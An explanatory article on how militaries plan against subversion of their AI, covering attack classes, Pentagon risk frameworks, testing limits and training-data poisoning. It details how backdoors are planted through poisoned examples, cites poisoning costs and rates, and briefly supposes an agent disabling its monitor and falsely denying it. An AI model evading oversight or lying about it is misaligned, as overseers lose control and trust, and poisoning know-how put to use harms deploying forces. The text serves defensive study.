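# How Armed Forces Plan Against Attacks on Their Own AI

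## What does it mean to turn a military's AI against its owner?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise targets, sort intelligence, answer staff questions and defend computer networks. An enemy can stop such a system by bombing the data centre or jamming the radio link. A less noticeable option is to subvert the system, which means making it serve the enemy's purpose while its owner keeps using it. A drone's recognition software might fail to recognise the enemy's trucks, or an office assistant might send a planning document to an outside address.

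Most public evidence on the subject is American. Outsiders can see much less of how Chinese or Russian forces protect their own AI.

### Models, agents and tooling

A model is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers called weights, not from rules a programmer wrote. A large model has billions of weights. In training, software feeds the model examples and adjusts the weights a little each time to bring the output closer to the wanted one. For a model that recognises vehicles, the examples are labelled pictures. For a language model, they are mostly text, and the first task is to predict what comes next. After training, the weights normally stay fixed. The owner then deploys the model, which means running it on new inputs, such as tonight's drone footage or a logistics officer's question.

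People don't write a model's weights by hand, and they can't check them line by line as a programmer checks code. The model learns its weights from training examples, so whoever influences those examples has some influence over its behaviour.

Different organisations often collect the data for a large model, train it, deploy it and build applications on it, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the main public guide to attacks on AI, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One company might train a general model on text from the internet, a second might train it further on specialised examples, and a third might connect it to an office system. An armed force that buys the finished system has seen little of how it was made.

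A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a language model that can act through software tools. Other software reads the model's output, carries out the search or command it contains, and puts the result back into the model's input. The cycle repeats until the job is done or something stops it. Tooling is the software around the model, including libraries, connectors to databases and mail systems, plug-ins, and update channels.

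### Military AI in service

Recognition models run on vehicles and drones and turn video, infrared or radar images into labels such as "tank", "truck" or "person". Some also help steer the vehicle or drone. In July 2025 the drone-software company Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract. Each kit is a small computer that lets a drone keep following a target when jamming cuts the pilot's signal. The model is therefore on board a drone that the enemy may shoot down and pick up.

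Decision-support systems combine reports, maps and sensor feeds for commanders. The best-known American one is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the start of Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, credited Maven with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. That figure doesn't show how many of the targets Maven proposed. Still, at that pace, a small, deliberate bias in the system's output could affect many strikes before anyone noticed.

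The office that runs Maven was called the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) until late 2026. It is now the Super Intelligence Office, because a presidential order required federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The change did not reflect an advance in the technology. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who now directs the Maven programme.

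Staff chat assistants do office work such as drafting, summarising, looking up policy and filling in travel forms. The US version is GenAI.mil, a web platform that the Pentagon opened in December 2025 to more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It started with Google's Gemini. On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added government versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Officials had also planned to offer Anthropic's Claude, but that plan collapsed when the company insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which a federal judge ruled illegal in August 2026.

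According to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026), all three models on the platform are cleared to handle controlled unclassified information at Impact Level 5, a Pentagon cloud-security standard. This information is sensitive enough to need specific safeguards but is not classified. An Impact Level describes the cloud environment where the data sits. It does not show whether the model in that environment would obey an instruction that an enemy had slipped into a document, although the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the defence department, wrote at the launch that certification made the tools "secure for operational use".

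Officials have given different figures for how many people use GenAI.mil. The announcement of the Grok launch gave 1.7 million unique users since December, as MeriTalk reported. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that on 22 September a senior research official, James Mazol, repeated that number and added that about half a million people seemed to use generative AI "pretty much every day". Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributed the larger figure to a top defence official. The platform can't have had more users in one week than in its whole life, so Mazol's total was probably some weeks old, though the officials may also have been counting different things. By either figure, more than half of the workforce has used the platform within a year of its launch.

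Many of these people also build agents. A senior official put the number at 100,000 earlier in 2026, and the Department of War later wrote of "hundreds of thousands" in the platform's first six months. Most of the agents probably do dull jobs. From the start, the department connected Gemini to Google Search and to document retrieval, in which software fetches relevant files and adds them to the model's input. It is now adding data from GAMECHANGER, a search engine that holds more than 50,000 defence policy documents. The search connection may well make answers more reliable, as the department says, but it also lets in text from the open web, which anyone can write.

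For now, the platform handles unclassified material. Mazol said the Pentagon also intends to put frontier models, the most capable commercial ones, on its secret and top-secret networks and in special access programmes, which have even tighter controls.

Cyber agents look for flaws in software, watch networks for intruders and, in some cases, repair what they find. Armed forces say little about the ones on their live networks, so the clearest public example is the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In the final, held in August 2025, systems working without human help found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and patched 43 of them. These were contest entries, not fielded systems, but they show that such an agent needs to be able to read code written by strangers and change code its owner depends on.

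### What an enemy might want

Security engineers classify the harm from an attack on a computer system by which of three properties it damages. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the information. Integrity means that the data and the system remain as the owner intended, and that the system works as intended. Availability means that authorised users can use the system when they need it. NIST's guide uses the same three categories but, as is common among researchers in the field, calls the first "privacy", even when the harm is the theft of a model's weights and no person's privacy is at stake.

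An enemy who tries to make an AI system produce wrong outputs is attacking its integrity. For example, a recognition model might label a missile launcher as a lorry, or a planning tool might rank a mined road as the safest. A wrong output serves the attacker best when it looks ordinary, because an absurd one would lead someone to check.

An attack on confidentiality exposes secrets. These may be in the model's weights, if the owner trained it on sensitive data, in the documents an assistant can search, or in what users have typed. An enemy may also want the model itself, to study it and prepare another attack.

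An enemy who turns an AI agent against its owner can do harm with the permissions the owner granted, such as the right to send mail, edit files or change network settings. The log then shows an authorised account doing something it was entitled to do. The attack begins as a breach of integrity, since the agent is now pursuing the attacker's goal. Depending on its permissions, the agent may then breach confidentiality by mailing out a file, or availability by deleting it.

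The last aim, lost trust in a working system, doesn't fit the headings well. The enemy wants commanders to stop using something that works. The effect is like a loss of availability, which Vassilev and colleagues define in terms of "timely and reliable access", but the system itself may have nothing wrong with it. One well-publicised failure might be enough, and so might a false report of one, which requires no access to the system. A force that can't tell whether a model has been subverted may keep trusting a subverted one or abandon a sound one.

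NIST adds one more aim, misuse enablement, for models that generate text or images. The attacker gets around the owner's restrictions to make the model produce something it should refuse. On a platform with a couple of million users, this attacker could be an insider or someone with an insider's password.

### The main classes of attack

NIST's guide sorts attacks by the type of AI, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge of the system. It separates predictive AI, which assigns labels or numbers, from generative AI, which produces text, images and other content.

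| Class | What the attacker does | Main harm |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Plants examples in training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants | Integrity, availability |
| Model poisoning | Alters the model itself, or supplies one with malicious changes already inside | Integrity, availability |
| Backdoor poisoning | Trains in hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger | Integrity |
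| Supply-chain attack | Tampers with data, a model or a plug-in before the owner receives it | Any |
| Evasion | Alters an input or a physical object so that a deployed model misreads it | Integrity |
| Energy-latency attack | Sends inputs that use up computing power and slow the service for everyone else | Availability |
| Model extraction | Copies a model's behaviour by sending queries and recording the answers | Confidentiality |
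| Model inversion and related attacks | Recover information about the training data from the model itself | Confidentiality |
| Direct prompting attack | Types in text that overrides the owner's instructions or restrictions | Any, including misuse |
| Indirect prompt injection | Places text in a document or web page that a language model will later read as an instruction | Any, including misuse |

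The classes overlap. A poisoned model from a supplier belongs in at least two rows, and a backdoor can come from poisoned data or from direct changes to the weights.

The guide is a civilian document published in March 2025, nine months before GenAI.mil opened, and its advice is voluntary. Its section on agent security is less than a page long. It also leaves ordinary hacking, such as a break-in at the server where a model runs, to older cybersecurity catalogues. That division makes sense for researchers but less for a military planner, because an intruder who breaks into the server and swaps the weights has subverted the model just as surely as one who poisoned its training data.

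### Enemy AI, and AI that goes wrong without an enemy

Subversion requires a target that has AI and relies on it. People often confuse subversion with an enemy's use of its own AI, such as using a language model to find holes in a network or recognition software to guide drones. The victim of that kind of attack might own no AI at all, and the remedies are mostly familiar, such as patching the software or shooting down the drone. An attack can involve both, for instance when an enemy's model writes the text that hijacks someone else's agent.

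The other confusion is harder to clear up, because an AI system can do alarming things even when no attacker is involved. Suppose an agent on a military network is given a routine instruction to finish a job quickly. It takes this as permission to switch off the software that monitors it, and denies having done so when asked.

The people on duty would see a disabled monitor and a false denial, which a competent enemy might also try to cause. What they do next depends on the cause. If an enemy is responsible, they have to find out how it got in, check whether it has reached other systems, and perhaps respond to a hostile act. If there is no enemy, the fault lies in the model or its instructions, and every other copy may share it. NIST's guide doesn't cover failures without an attacker. An armed force can separate the two categories in its plans, but it will often have to start an investigation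 without knowing which one applies.

Unprompted misbehaviour can also make subversion easier. If an agent already tends to treat certain routine instructions as permission to weaken its monitoring, an enemy only has to get such an instruction to the agent, without corrupting the model.

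## How does planning for attacks on AI differ from conventional cyber planning?

Armed forces had procedures for approving computer systems long before they bought AI. The American one is the Risk Management Framework, which the Pentagon adapted from a civilian framework by NIST. The Pentagon's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022) sets out the current rules, which apply to anything with digital capabilities, including weapons and stand-alone machines, with no exemption for AI. Most of the procedure suits AI as well as it suits conventional software, but some of its assumptions about software hold less well for a trained model.

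### The conventional procedure

Suppose an army wants to run a model on a server to find enemy trucks in drone video. The framework takes the project through seven steps: prepare, categorise, select, implement, assess, authorise and monitor.

In the prepare step, staff name the people responsible, list the kinds of information the server will handle and assess the risks. The authorising official, who will later approve or reject the system, sets the authorisation boundary, which defines the hardware and software the approval will cover. The system's owner then categorises the server by how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do. Integrity would probably rate high, since a wrong label could lead to a strike on the wrong vehicle.

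The owner next selects controls, which are safeguards such as access rules, audit logs or encrypted storage, to match the rating. The owner starts from a standard set, adjusts it to the system and implements it. An assessor who is independent enough from the project checks that the controls are in place, work as intended and have the desired effect.

Assessors usually find flaws. The owner fixes what it can and enters the rest in a "plan of action and milestones", a running list of known flaws and planned fixes. The authorising official receives this list with the security plan and the assessment report, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The official can approve the system, approve it with conditions, allow only testing, or refuse. Only government personnel with expertise in the technology concerned can hold this job, and their annual appraisals cover how well they manage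 risk. For nuclear command and control, the authorising official is the head of US Strategic Command.

Monitoring then continues until the army disposes of the server. Staff retest the controls, record changes to the system and its surroundings, and report to the authorising official, who can change the decision.

### Assess Only, the route for models

The framework authorises whole systems. A component, a piece of software or an outside service instead goes through a shorter process called "Assess Only", in which staff check it and the results go into the file of the system that will contain it.

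The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025), which adapts the framework to AI, treats a model as a part, so the server or cloud service that hosts the model needs an authorisation but the model does not need its own. For the truck-finding model, the team would collect evidence on where the model came from, how its makers trained it, what software it contains, and how it did in scans and security tests. The team would also review the code and check that nobody had altered the model file. An assessor looks at this evidence together with the server's, and the authorising official makes one decision about both.

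The arrangement saves a lot of work, because one server can host many models and developers replace them often. According to the guide, adding a model to an approved system "will typically not require a new system authorization". The authorising official can still demand one, and should if the new model changes the risk. That is hard to judge from the usual evidence, because new weights can change what the system does without changing its accounts, network connections or server settings.

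The department acknowledges that nobody has a general answer to how much evidence about a model is enough. It has also decided that authorising officials "are not responsible for model performance", though performance figures should inform their decisions. This division makes sense for a payroll system, where the security staff don't need to know whether the program calculates tax correctly, but less sense for a recognition model, because an enemy attacks the model's performance directly. If the model misses a truck, the cause could be a performance problem for the data scientists or a security breach for the cyber staff, and at first neither group may know which.

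One rule in the 2022 framework could close part of this gap by requiring a system's risk rating to reflect "the most severe threat to any individual component". On a strict reading, a doubtful model makes the whole system doubtful, even if the server it runs on is well protected. It isn't public how strictly authorising officials read the rule for models.

### What the 2025 Construct changed

In September 2025 the Department of War (2025) announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct to replace an approach it criticised for "static checklists and manual processes". The main complaint was that an assessment described a system on one day, while the system and the threats to it kept changing. Shery Thomas, an IT officer at Navy Installations Command, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *New DOW Cyber Construct Aims for 'Machine-Speed' Defense* that the biggest hurdle was getting people out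 of "a three-year approval process" and into treating security as a continuous state.

The Construct has five phases. On the official chart, the Department of Defense's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, each phase corresponds to steps of the old framework:

| Phase in the Construct | Steps in the Risk Management Framework |
|---|---|
| Design | Prepare, categorise, select |
| Build | Implement |
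| Test | Assess |
| Onboard | Authorise |
| Operations | Monitor |

The steps remain, and the changes are mostly in how staff carry them out. Systems start feeding data to automated monitoring during the build phase. Testers try to break into high-risk systems. Once a system is in use, dashboards and alerts track its condition, and a watch officer can disconnect it if a serious risk appears.

How much of this is new is debatable. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, reports in *Defense Industry Welcomes Initial CSRMC Policy* that in late 2025 the policy consisted of a two-page outline and a graphic, and that a government shutdown had delayed the implementation plan. Magdalena LoGrande, a cybersecurity engineer at the contractor Sigma Defense, asked whether it was "just a name change", since the old framework was already moving towards continuous monitoring. Michael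 Smith of the security company DigiCert expected checklists to return, because each control must be tested and each test recorded. The old name, Risk Management Framework (RMF), also remains in use. The Department of Defense's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct Strategic Tenets* refers to training "RMF practitioners", and in July 2026 the Department of War's online library still listed guides for fitting purchases to the RMF.

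Neither the announcement nor the chart mentions AI. Continuous monitoring should help in one respect, since a model's accuracy can fall between reviews as conditions diverge from its training data. Another of the Construct's principles, "reciprocity", is riskier for AI. It means that one office accepts another's assessment instead of repeating it, so if the first assessor missed a backdoor, every office that reuses the assessment accepts the backdoor too. The AI guide does ask offices to review the evidence against their own intended use. That review would catch a model trained on desert images before it was used in Norway, but it probably wouldn't catch a hidden trigger.

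### Where the assumptions weaken

A conventional threat model for the truck-finding server might describe foreign hackers who steal a password, get into the server and copy the video. A threat model for the AI has to include those hackers, but also an enemy supply company that has no network access and could fool the AI by painting its trucks.

**Flaws and patches.** Cyber planners usually think of a flaw as a mistake in code. A public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives each known flaw a number. Scanners compare installed software with the list, suppliers issue patches, and US Cyber Command sends alerts about what to install. This works for the software around a model. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, give the example of CVE-2023-29374, a flaw in LangChain, a popular library for connecting language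 models to other software. Developers could find and correct the function that let an attacker run code.

A recognition model might overlook any truck with a certain painted pattern even though no line of its code is wrong. The behaviour comes from a very large number of weights acting together, so it has no CVE number and a scanner won't detect it. The owner can retrain the model on pictures of painted trucks, but retraining may change how it handles everything else, so the team has to test it all again. It is also unclear how to record such a weakness in the plan of action and milestones, where the department wants owners to track unresolved risks and close them. The entry "An enemy can fool this model with altered images" would be true of most recognition models, but nobody could give it a closing date. The authorising official must therefore either refuse the system or accept the risk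 in writing.

**Data and instructions.** Engineers try to keep a program's instructions separate from the data it handles. When they fail, an attacker can type a database command into a form that asks for a name, and the database may run it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the program's own command and the user's entry to the database separately, so the database never runs the entry as a command.

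Language models don't separate instructions from data. The owner's instructions, the user's question and the contents of a retrieved document all reach the model as text, and the model has to infer from that text which parts to obey. A conventional input check can confirm that a file is a real PDF of a reasonable size, but it can't reliably detect whether a paragraph in the file will act as an instruction. Smith and Ingram of Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, still recommend input checks, but they also want limits on all automation in agents, because ordinary language is so flexible that attacks written in it are hard to predict.

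The authorisation boundary works well when the things that need protecting are inside it. The department requires a security agreement before an AI system exchanges data with a system outside the boundary, which is reasonable for a link to another headquarters. But the truck-finding model also depends on training pictures that other people collected and labelled, perhaps years earlier. It depends too on whatever is in front of the camera, which a security agreement cannot cover.

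The guide does extend the paperwork to the training data, asking for documents on its origin and reliability. The physical scene is harder to deal with. Armed forces faced hostile physical inputs such as camouflage, decoys and false radio signals before machine learning, but intelligence and electronic warfare staff handled them, so cyber assessors could leave them alone. A decoy may now exploit a quirk in a recognition model's weights that would never fool a person, so someone who understands the model has to look for it.

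Much of cyber defence consists of looking for traces of intrusion, such as a failed login, a new account or a connection to a strange address. An enemy who repaints a truck to fool an image-recognition model leaves none of these. The camera and video feed work normally, the model reports no vehicle, and any log entry shows a routine result. An instruction hidden in a document also reaches the model by a route that the system's owner set up and approved.

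Better logging would help, because an owner who keeps the inputs as well as the outputs can review the frames in which the model missed something. But a small drone may not have room to store them, an enemy may recover the wreckage, and someone has to suspect a problem first. The department asks AI teams to watch for departures from the model's trained behaviour and for floods of junk data meant to influence it. If the model found 40 trucks a day last week and finds five a day this week, the enemy may have moved its trucks, hidden them under nets, or learned how to fool the model. The monitoring data look the same in all three cases, so the staff need another source, such as a patrol or a radar image, to tell them apart.

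Officials want users of the Construct to distinguish malfunctions from malicious activity in real time. Thomas said teams could now do this for cyber anomalies, with the help of special response cells and "zero-trust" networks, which verify every request, even those from inside the network. Those methods show who connected to what, but they are little help when a model misreads a normal-looking picture from an authorised camera.

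After a conventional attack, staff work out when the intruder got in and restore a backup from before that date. This doesn't work if someone poisoned the truck model's training data, because every version has the backdoor, including the first. The standard integrity check won't reveal the backdoor, because it only shows that the file is the one the army approved.

Restoring the model does not help against an evasion attack, because the attack never altered the model and the restored copy will miss the same trucks. If a model keeps learning in service, an enemy may have fed it misleading data over months, so there is no single date to go back to. Rolling back to an earlier version is still useful when the owner knows when the tampering happened.

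| What conventional planning assumes | Where it weakens for AI | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw is a coding mistake with a catalogue number and a patch | It may be a learned behaviour spread across the weights | Scans and patches for servers, libraries and connectors |
| Software can keep data apart from instructions | A language model receives both as text | Limits on what the model's output can set in motion |
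| The important parts are inside the boundary | The model also depends on training data and the physical scene | Provenance records and demands on suppliers |
| An attack involves an intrusion, which leaves traces | Altered objects and documents come in by approved routes | Intrusion detection against theft of, or tampering with, weights |
| A backup restores a sound system | Every copy may be poisoned, and evasion works on a sound model | Backups against deletion and tampering of known date |
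| Good test results predict good behaviour in service | An enemy can choose inputs that ordinary tests almost never include | Tests of everyday reliability |

### What 10,000 clean tests are worth

Suppose the truck-finding model has a backdoor whose trigger appears by chance in one image in a million. Testers run the model on 10,000 images picked at random from the kind of video it will process in service, and it handles all of them correctly.

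Each image had a one-in-a-million chance of containing the trigger, so testers who checked 10,000 images had only about a 1% chance of seeing it even once (1 − 0.999999^10,000 ≈ 0.01). For a 95% chance, they would need about three million images, and they would also have to notice that the resulting error was more than an ordinary mistake.

The testers can still draw a valid conclusion from their 10,000 successes. Call the true failure rate on random images *p*. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, a clean run is unlikely, so a clean run is evidence that *p* is small. To find how small, set the chance of a clean run at 5% and solve for *p*:

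(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* tests without a failure, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, or three in 10,000 for 10,000 tests.

The backdoored model passes easily because its trigger causes a failure on only one in a million random images, 1/300 of the bound. The claim that the model fails on fewer than three random images in 10,000 is well supported, but it doesn't apply when an enemy chooses the image.

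If the server handles 10,000 images a day, the trigger will appear by chance about once every 100 days, and the staff will probably blame the error on bad light. But if an enemy who knows the trigger paints it on 200 trucks, the system can miss nearly all of them in one morning. A good backdoor works almost every time the trigger is present, and the 10,000 tests didn't measure that failure rate, which is the one that matters to the enemy.

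One in a million is also a high estimate. If the trigger for a language model were ten random letters, there would be about 140 trillion possibilities. A tester checking a million a second would need more than four years to try them all, and would first have to know the trigger's length.

Real tests are often weaker than the formula suggests. The rule of three applies only to independent tests, and 10,000 frames from one flight aren't independent, because each frame looks much like the one before. The tested model may also differ from the one in service, because engineers often compress a model to fit a drone's small computer. The army has to test the version it will fly. Smith and Ingram describe research in which attackers used the compression itself as the trigger, so that the bad behaviour appeared only in the compressed version.

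Conventional software has a similar problem, because a dishonest programmer can write code that misbehaves on one date or for one password, and random tests will almost certainly miss it. But another programmer can read that code and may see the suspicious line, which nobody can do with a large model's weights. Testers therefore have to search deliberately for bad inputs, as an enemy would. SABER, a DARPA programme for attacking the military's own AI, is based on this idea. Even a determined search that finds nothing doesn't give a bound like 3/*n*, because the testers don't know what share of the enemy's possible attacks they tried.

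### MITRE ATLAS

The usual starting point for choosing how to attack a model is ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older and widely used catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary networks. Both group techniques by tactic, meaning the attacker's aim at each stage. ATLAS's reconnaissance tactic, for instance, includes searching a victim's published research for clues about its models. Pentagon officials relied heavily on ATLAS when they matched threats to controls in their AI guide.

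A planner can use it as a list of prompts. For the truck-finding model, the planner would ask who could learn how the model works, who could send it images and see its answers, and who had handled the training data. For each enemy with the necessary access, the planner would identify the relevant techniques and look for controls that might stop them.

A CVE entry names a flaw in a particular product, so a scanner can report whether a machine has it. An ATLAS entry instead describes a method that worked on somebody's system. The army can't tell from the entry whether the truck model is vulnerable, and no patch comes with it.

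The catalogue also has gaps. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) lists 93 threats, of which 26 came from incidents in ATLAS, 12 from a separate database of AI incidents and 55 from research papers. Several were missing from ATLAS, including ways to copy commercial language models through their query interfaces and to extract memorised training data. These findings need some caution, because the researchers used a language model to pull details from more than 300 papers, and they list GPT-2, a language model, among convolutional networks, which are designed mainly for images. MITRE may also have filled some of the gaps since. A more lasting limit is that a public catalogue can't include attacks that the victim never noticed or that an armed force kept secret.

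### Is AI security a separate discipline?

Some specialists think AI security is mostly ordinary security applied to a new kind of software. They have good evidence on how attackers get in. Smith and Ingram point out that an ordinary cyberattack on the AI is often more practical than the mathematical attacks in research papers if the attacker has access to the computers. Such an attacker can alter the model file or slow the server down without having to design images that fool the model. The research attacks may also fail outside the laboratory.

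The known incidents mostly fit this view. In early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a public model-sharing site. The models contained conventional malware that could run when someone loaded the file. In late 2022 attackers uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a standard toolkit for building models. Some developers' computers installed it automatically, and it collected usernames and private files. Neither attack required knowledge of machine learning. Foundjem and colleagues examined machine-learning software projects and found that the most frequent flaws were also old ones, such as poor input checks and buffer overflows, in which a program writes data past the end of the memory set aside for it. On this evidence, an armed force with a limited budget should put the security of its servers, accounts and suppliers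 first.

The evidence is biased toward attacks that are easy to detect. Malware in a model file shows up in a scan, and a stolen password often shows up in a log, but a well-made backdoor in the weights may never be found, so counts of known incidents tend to leave it out. Smith and Ingram's comparison also assumes that the attacker already has access to the computers. An enemy army may find the server very hard to reach, but it can always change how its own trucks look to the AI.

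Others argue that AI needs its own security methods. In *When AI Turns Against the Machine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Captain Scott Pleasants, a US Army Reserve officer, argues that existing frameworks weren't designed for attacks on AI. He says a poisoned model can pass every standard evaluation, and the damage may look just like a software defect or a gradual loss of accuracy. He therefore wants armed forces to test the model itself as well as the networks around it, and to keep a verifiable chain of custody for its data and weights. The arithmetic of random testing supports his claim that a poisoned model can pass standard evaluations.

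Pleasants's other evidence is thinner. He states that defences against these attacks exist but go largely unused in operational systems, and he gives no figures. His main example is the October 2022 attack on Ukraine's power grid, in which Sandworm, a Russian military hacking unit, tripped circuit breakers through the grid's own control software. This was a conventional intrusion into a system without AI, and it was conventional defences that failed. In one of the four attacks on AI that he describes, the attacker also has to get into the software that shares out work in a data centre first, before feeding it false readings.

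Both positions seem partly right. Conventional security covers most of the ways to reach a model, and if an armed force neglected it, attackers could easily subvert its models without any AI expertise. But conventional security has no good way to establish that a model's weights are sound, or that a sound model will cope with inputs an enemy has designed. Congress seems to have concluded that the existing rules needed an addition, since Section 1512 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 orders a Pentagon policy specifically on AI security.

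In practice, the methods can be used together. Smith and Ingram describe an assessment with three parts: attacks on the model, a cyber assessment of the AI component, and a test of how well the AI performs in contested conditions unlike those it was developed in. Most cyber teams could do the cyber assessment now. The other two parts need people who understand machine learning, and field tests also need a range, vehicles and someone to play the enemy. The authorising official must also understand the results. The 2022 rules already require that official to have relevant expertise in the system's technology, which for the truck-finding server would include knowing why 10,000 clean tests are such weak evidence of how it would handle a painted truck.

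## How can a model be subverted before it enters service?

Several organisations usually handle a model before an armed force tests it, and updates keep arriving afterwards. An enemy who can interfere with the data, the training, the stored file or an update doesn't have to break into the armed force's network to subvert the model.

### Public web data

Pretraining, the first and largest stage in making a language model, uses an enormous amount of text, mostly from the public web. Programs called crawlers copy the pages, and filters discard the worst of them. There is far too much text for people to read, so an attacker's page may end up in the training data.

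Researchers have known for some years that poisoning training data can be cheap. Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses, so anyone who buys a lapsed address can control what developers later download from it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of attacks on generative AI, recounts that such an attack could poison 0.01% of a dataset of 400 million images, or about 40,000 images, for about $60.

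### Hired labelling

A recognition model also needs labelled pictures, so many that developers often hire contractors to label them. A dishonest labeller may be able to plant a backdoor by changing labels alone, as attackers did in research that Smith and Ingram cite.

Little research exists on how easily an enemy could get people into such a workforce. In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues that the United States should covertly poison the training data of Chinese and Russian military AI. He considers recruiting an engineer on the other side the hardest and riskiest method, but also the one most likely to work. He adds that American forces are vulnerable to the same attack because they rely on open-source, commercial and foreign-derived datasets. Conti cites no case in which an armed force has done this, so his article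 is evidence only of interest in the method.

### How poisoned examples become a backdoor

Smith and Ingram describe a 2017 experiment in which a small yellow square on a stop sign made a poisoned model classify it as a speed-limit sign. The same method would work on trucks. For example, a dishonest contractor could slip 200 pictures of trucks with a yellow square on the door, labelled "no vehicle", into an army's set of 100,000 training pictures.

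1. Early in training, the model learns that a truck's shape means "truck", because this gives the right answer on thousands of ordinary pictures.
2. On the 200 poisoned pictures, this rule now gives the wrong answer, according to the labels. The training software adjusts the weights to reduce the error.
3. Some adjustments make the model pay less attention to the truck's shape. These cause mistakes on ordinary pictures, so later training reverses them.
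4. Other adjustments make the yellow square count against "truck". Ordinary pictures contain no yellow squares, so nothing reverses these, and they build up until the square outweighs the shape.

A toy model with one adjustable weight, *w*, shows why accuracy tests miss the result:

score = −3 + 6*T* + *wS*

*T* is 1 if the picture contains a truck's shape and 0 if it doesn't, and *S* is 1 if it contains a yellow square and 0 if it doesn't. The model answers "truck" when the score is above zero. An ordinary truck scores 3 and an empty road scores −3. A truck with a yellow square also scores 3 while *w* is zero, but the poisoned pictures lower *w*. When *w* reaches −6, the truck with the square scores −3, the same as an empty road.

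In an ordinary test picture *S* is zero, so *wS* is zero whatever *w* is. The poisoned model therefore gives exactly the same answers as a clean one on ordinary pictures, however many are tested. A real network spreads the effect of the square over many weights, so the match is only approximate, but the principle is the same.

Developers often set aside part of a dataset and test the model on it after training. If the contractor poisoned the whole delivery, that part also contains painted trucks labelled "no vehicle", and the test counts each one the model misses as a correct answer.

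### The 250-document study

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would have made larger models harder to poison because they train on more data. In October 2025 a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues). They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (essentially weights). Each model trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter.

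The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and random tokens. The team also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of data. It ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

To test the models, the researchers had them continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and measured the output's perplexity, or how unpredictable it was. A rise of 50 already means visibly damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents weren't enough at any size. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect it.

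The poisoned share for the largest model works out as follows:

- Poisoned text: 250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 tokens
- All training text: 13 billion parameters × 20 = 260 billion tokens
- Share: 420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

That is about one token in 620,000. If the attack had required 0.1% of the data, a share used in earlier work, it would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

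However, the planted behaviour was gibberish. An enemy might silence an assistant by putting the trigger on pages it will retrieve, but the staff would notice at once. A subtle military error, such as always underestimating one enemy's fuel stocks, has to look like normal output, and the experiment gives little indication of how many documents it would take to plant one. Anthropic wrote that it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The team also didn't test whether the backdoor survives post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

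The researchers ran a separate experiment on fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. They taught an 8-billion-parameter model to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the dataset, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

Anthropic also argued that the result helps attackers less than it seems to, because their main difficulty was always getting particular text into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how hard this is for someone who posts comments on other people's websites. They found comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 crawled pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of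 those pages then passed the filters. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the data, which commenting software could do.

The real number is probably higher. Graf and colleagues didn't post their comments on live websites, some of which would have blocked them. The comments also averaged under 40 words, so 250 of them contain far less poisoned text than the 250 long documents in the earlier study.

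### Harmful actions and subtle bias

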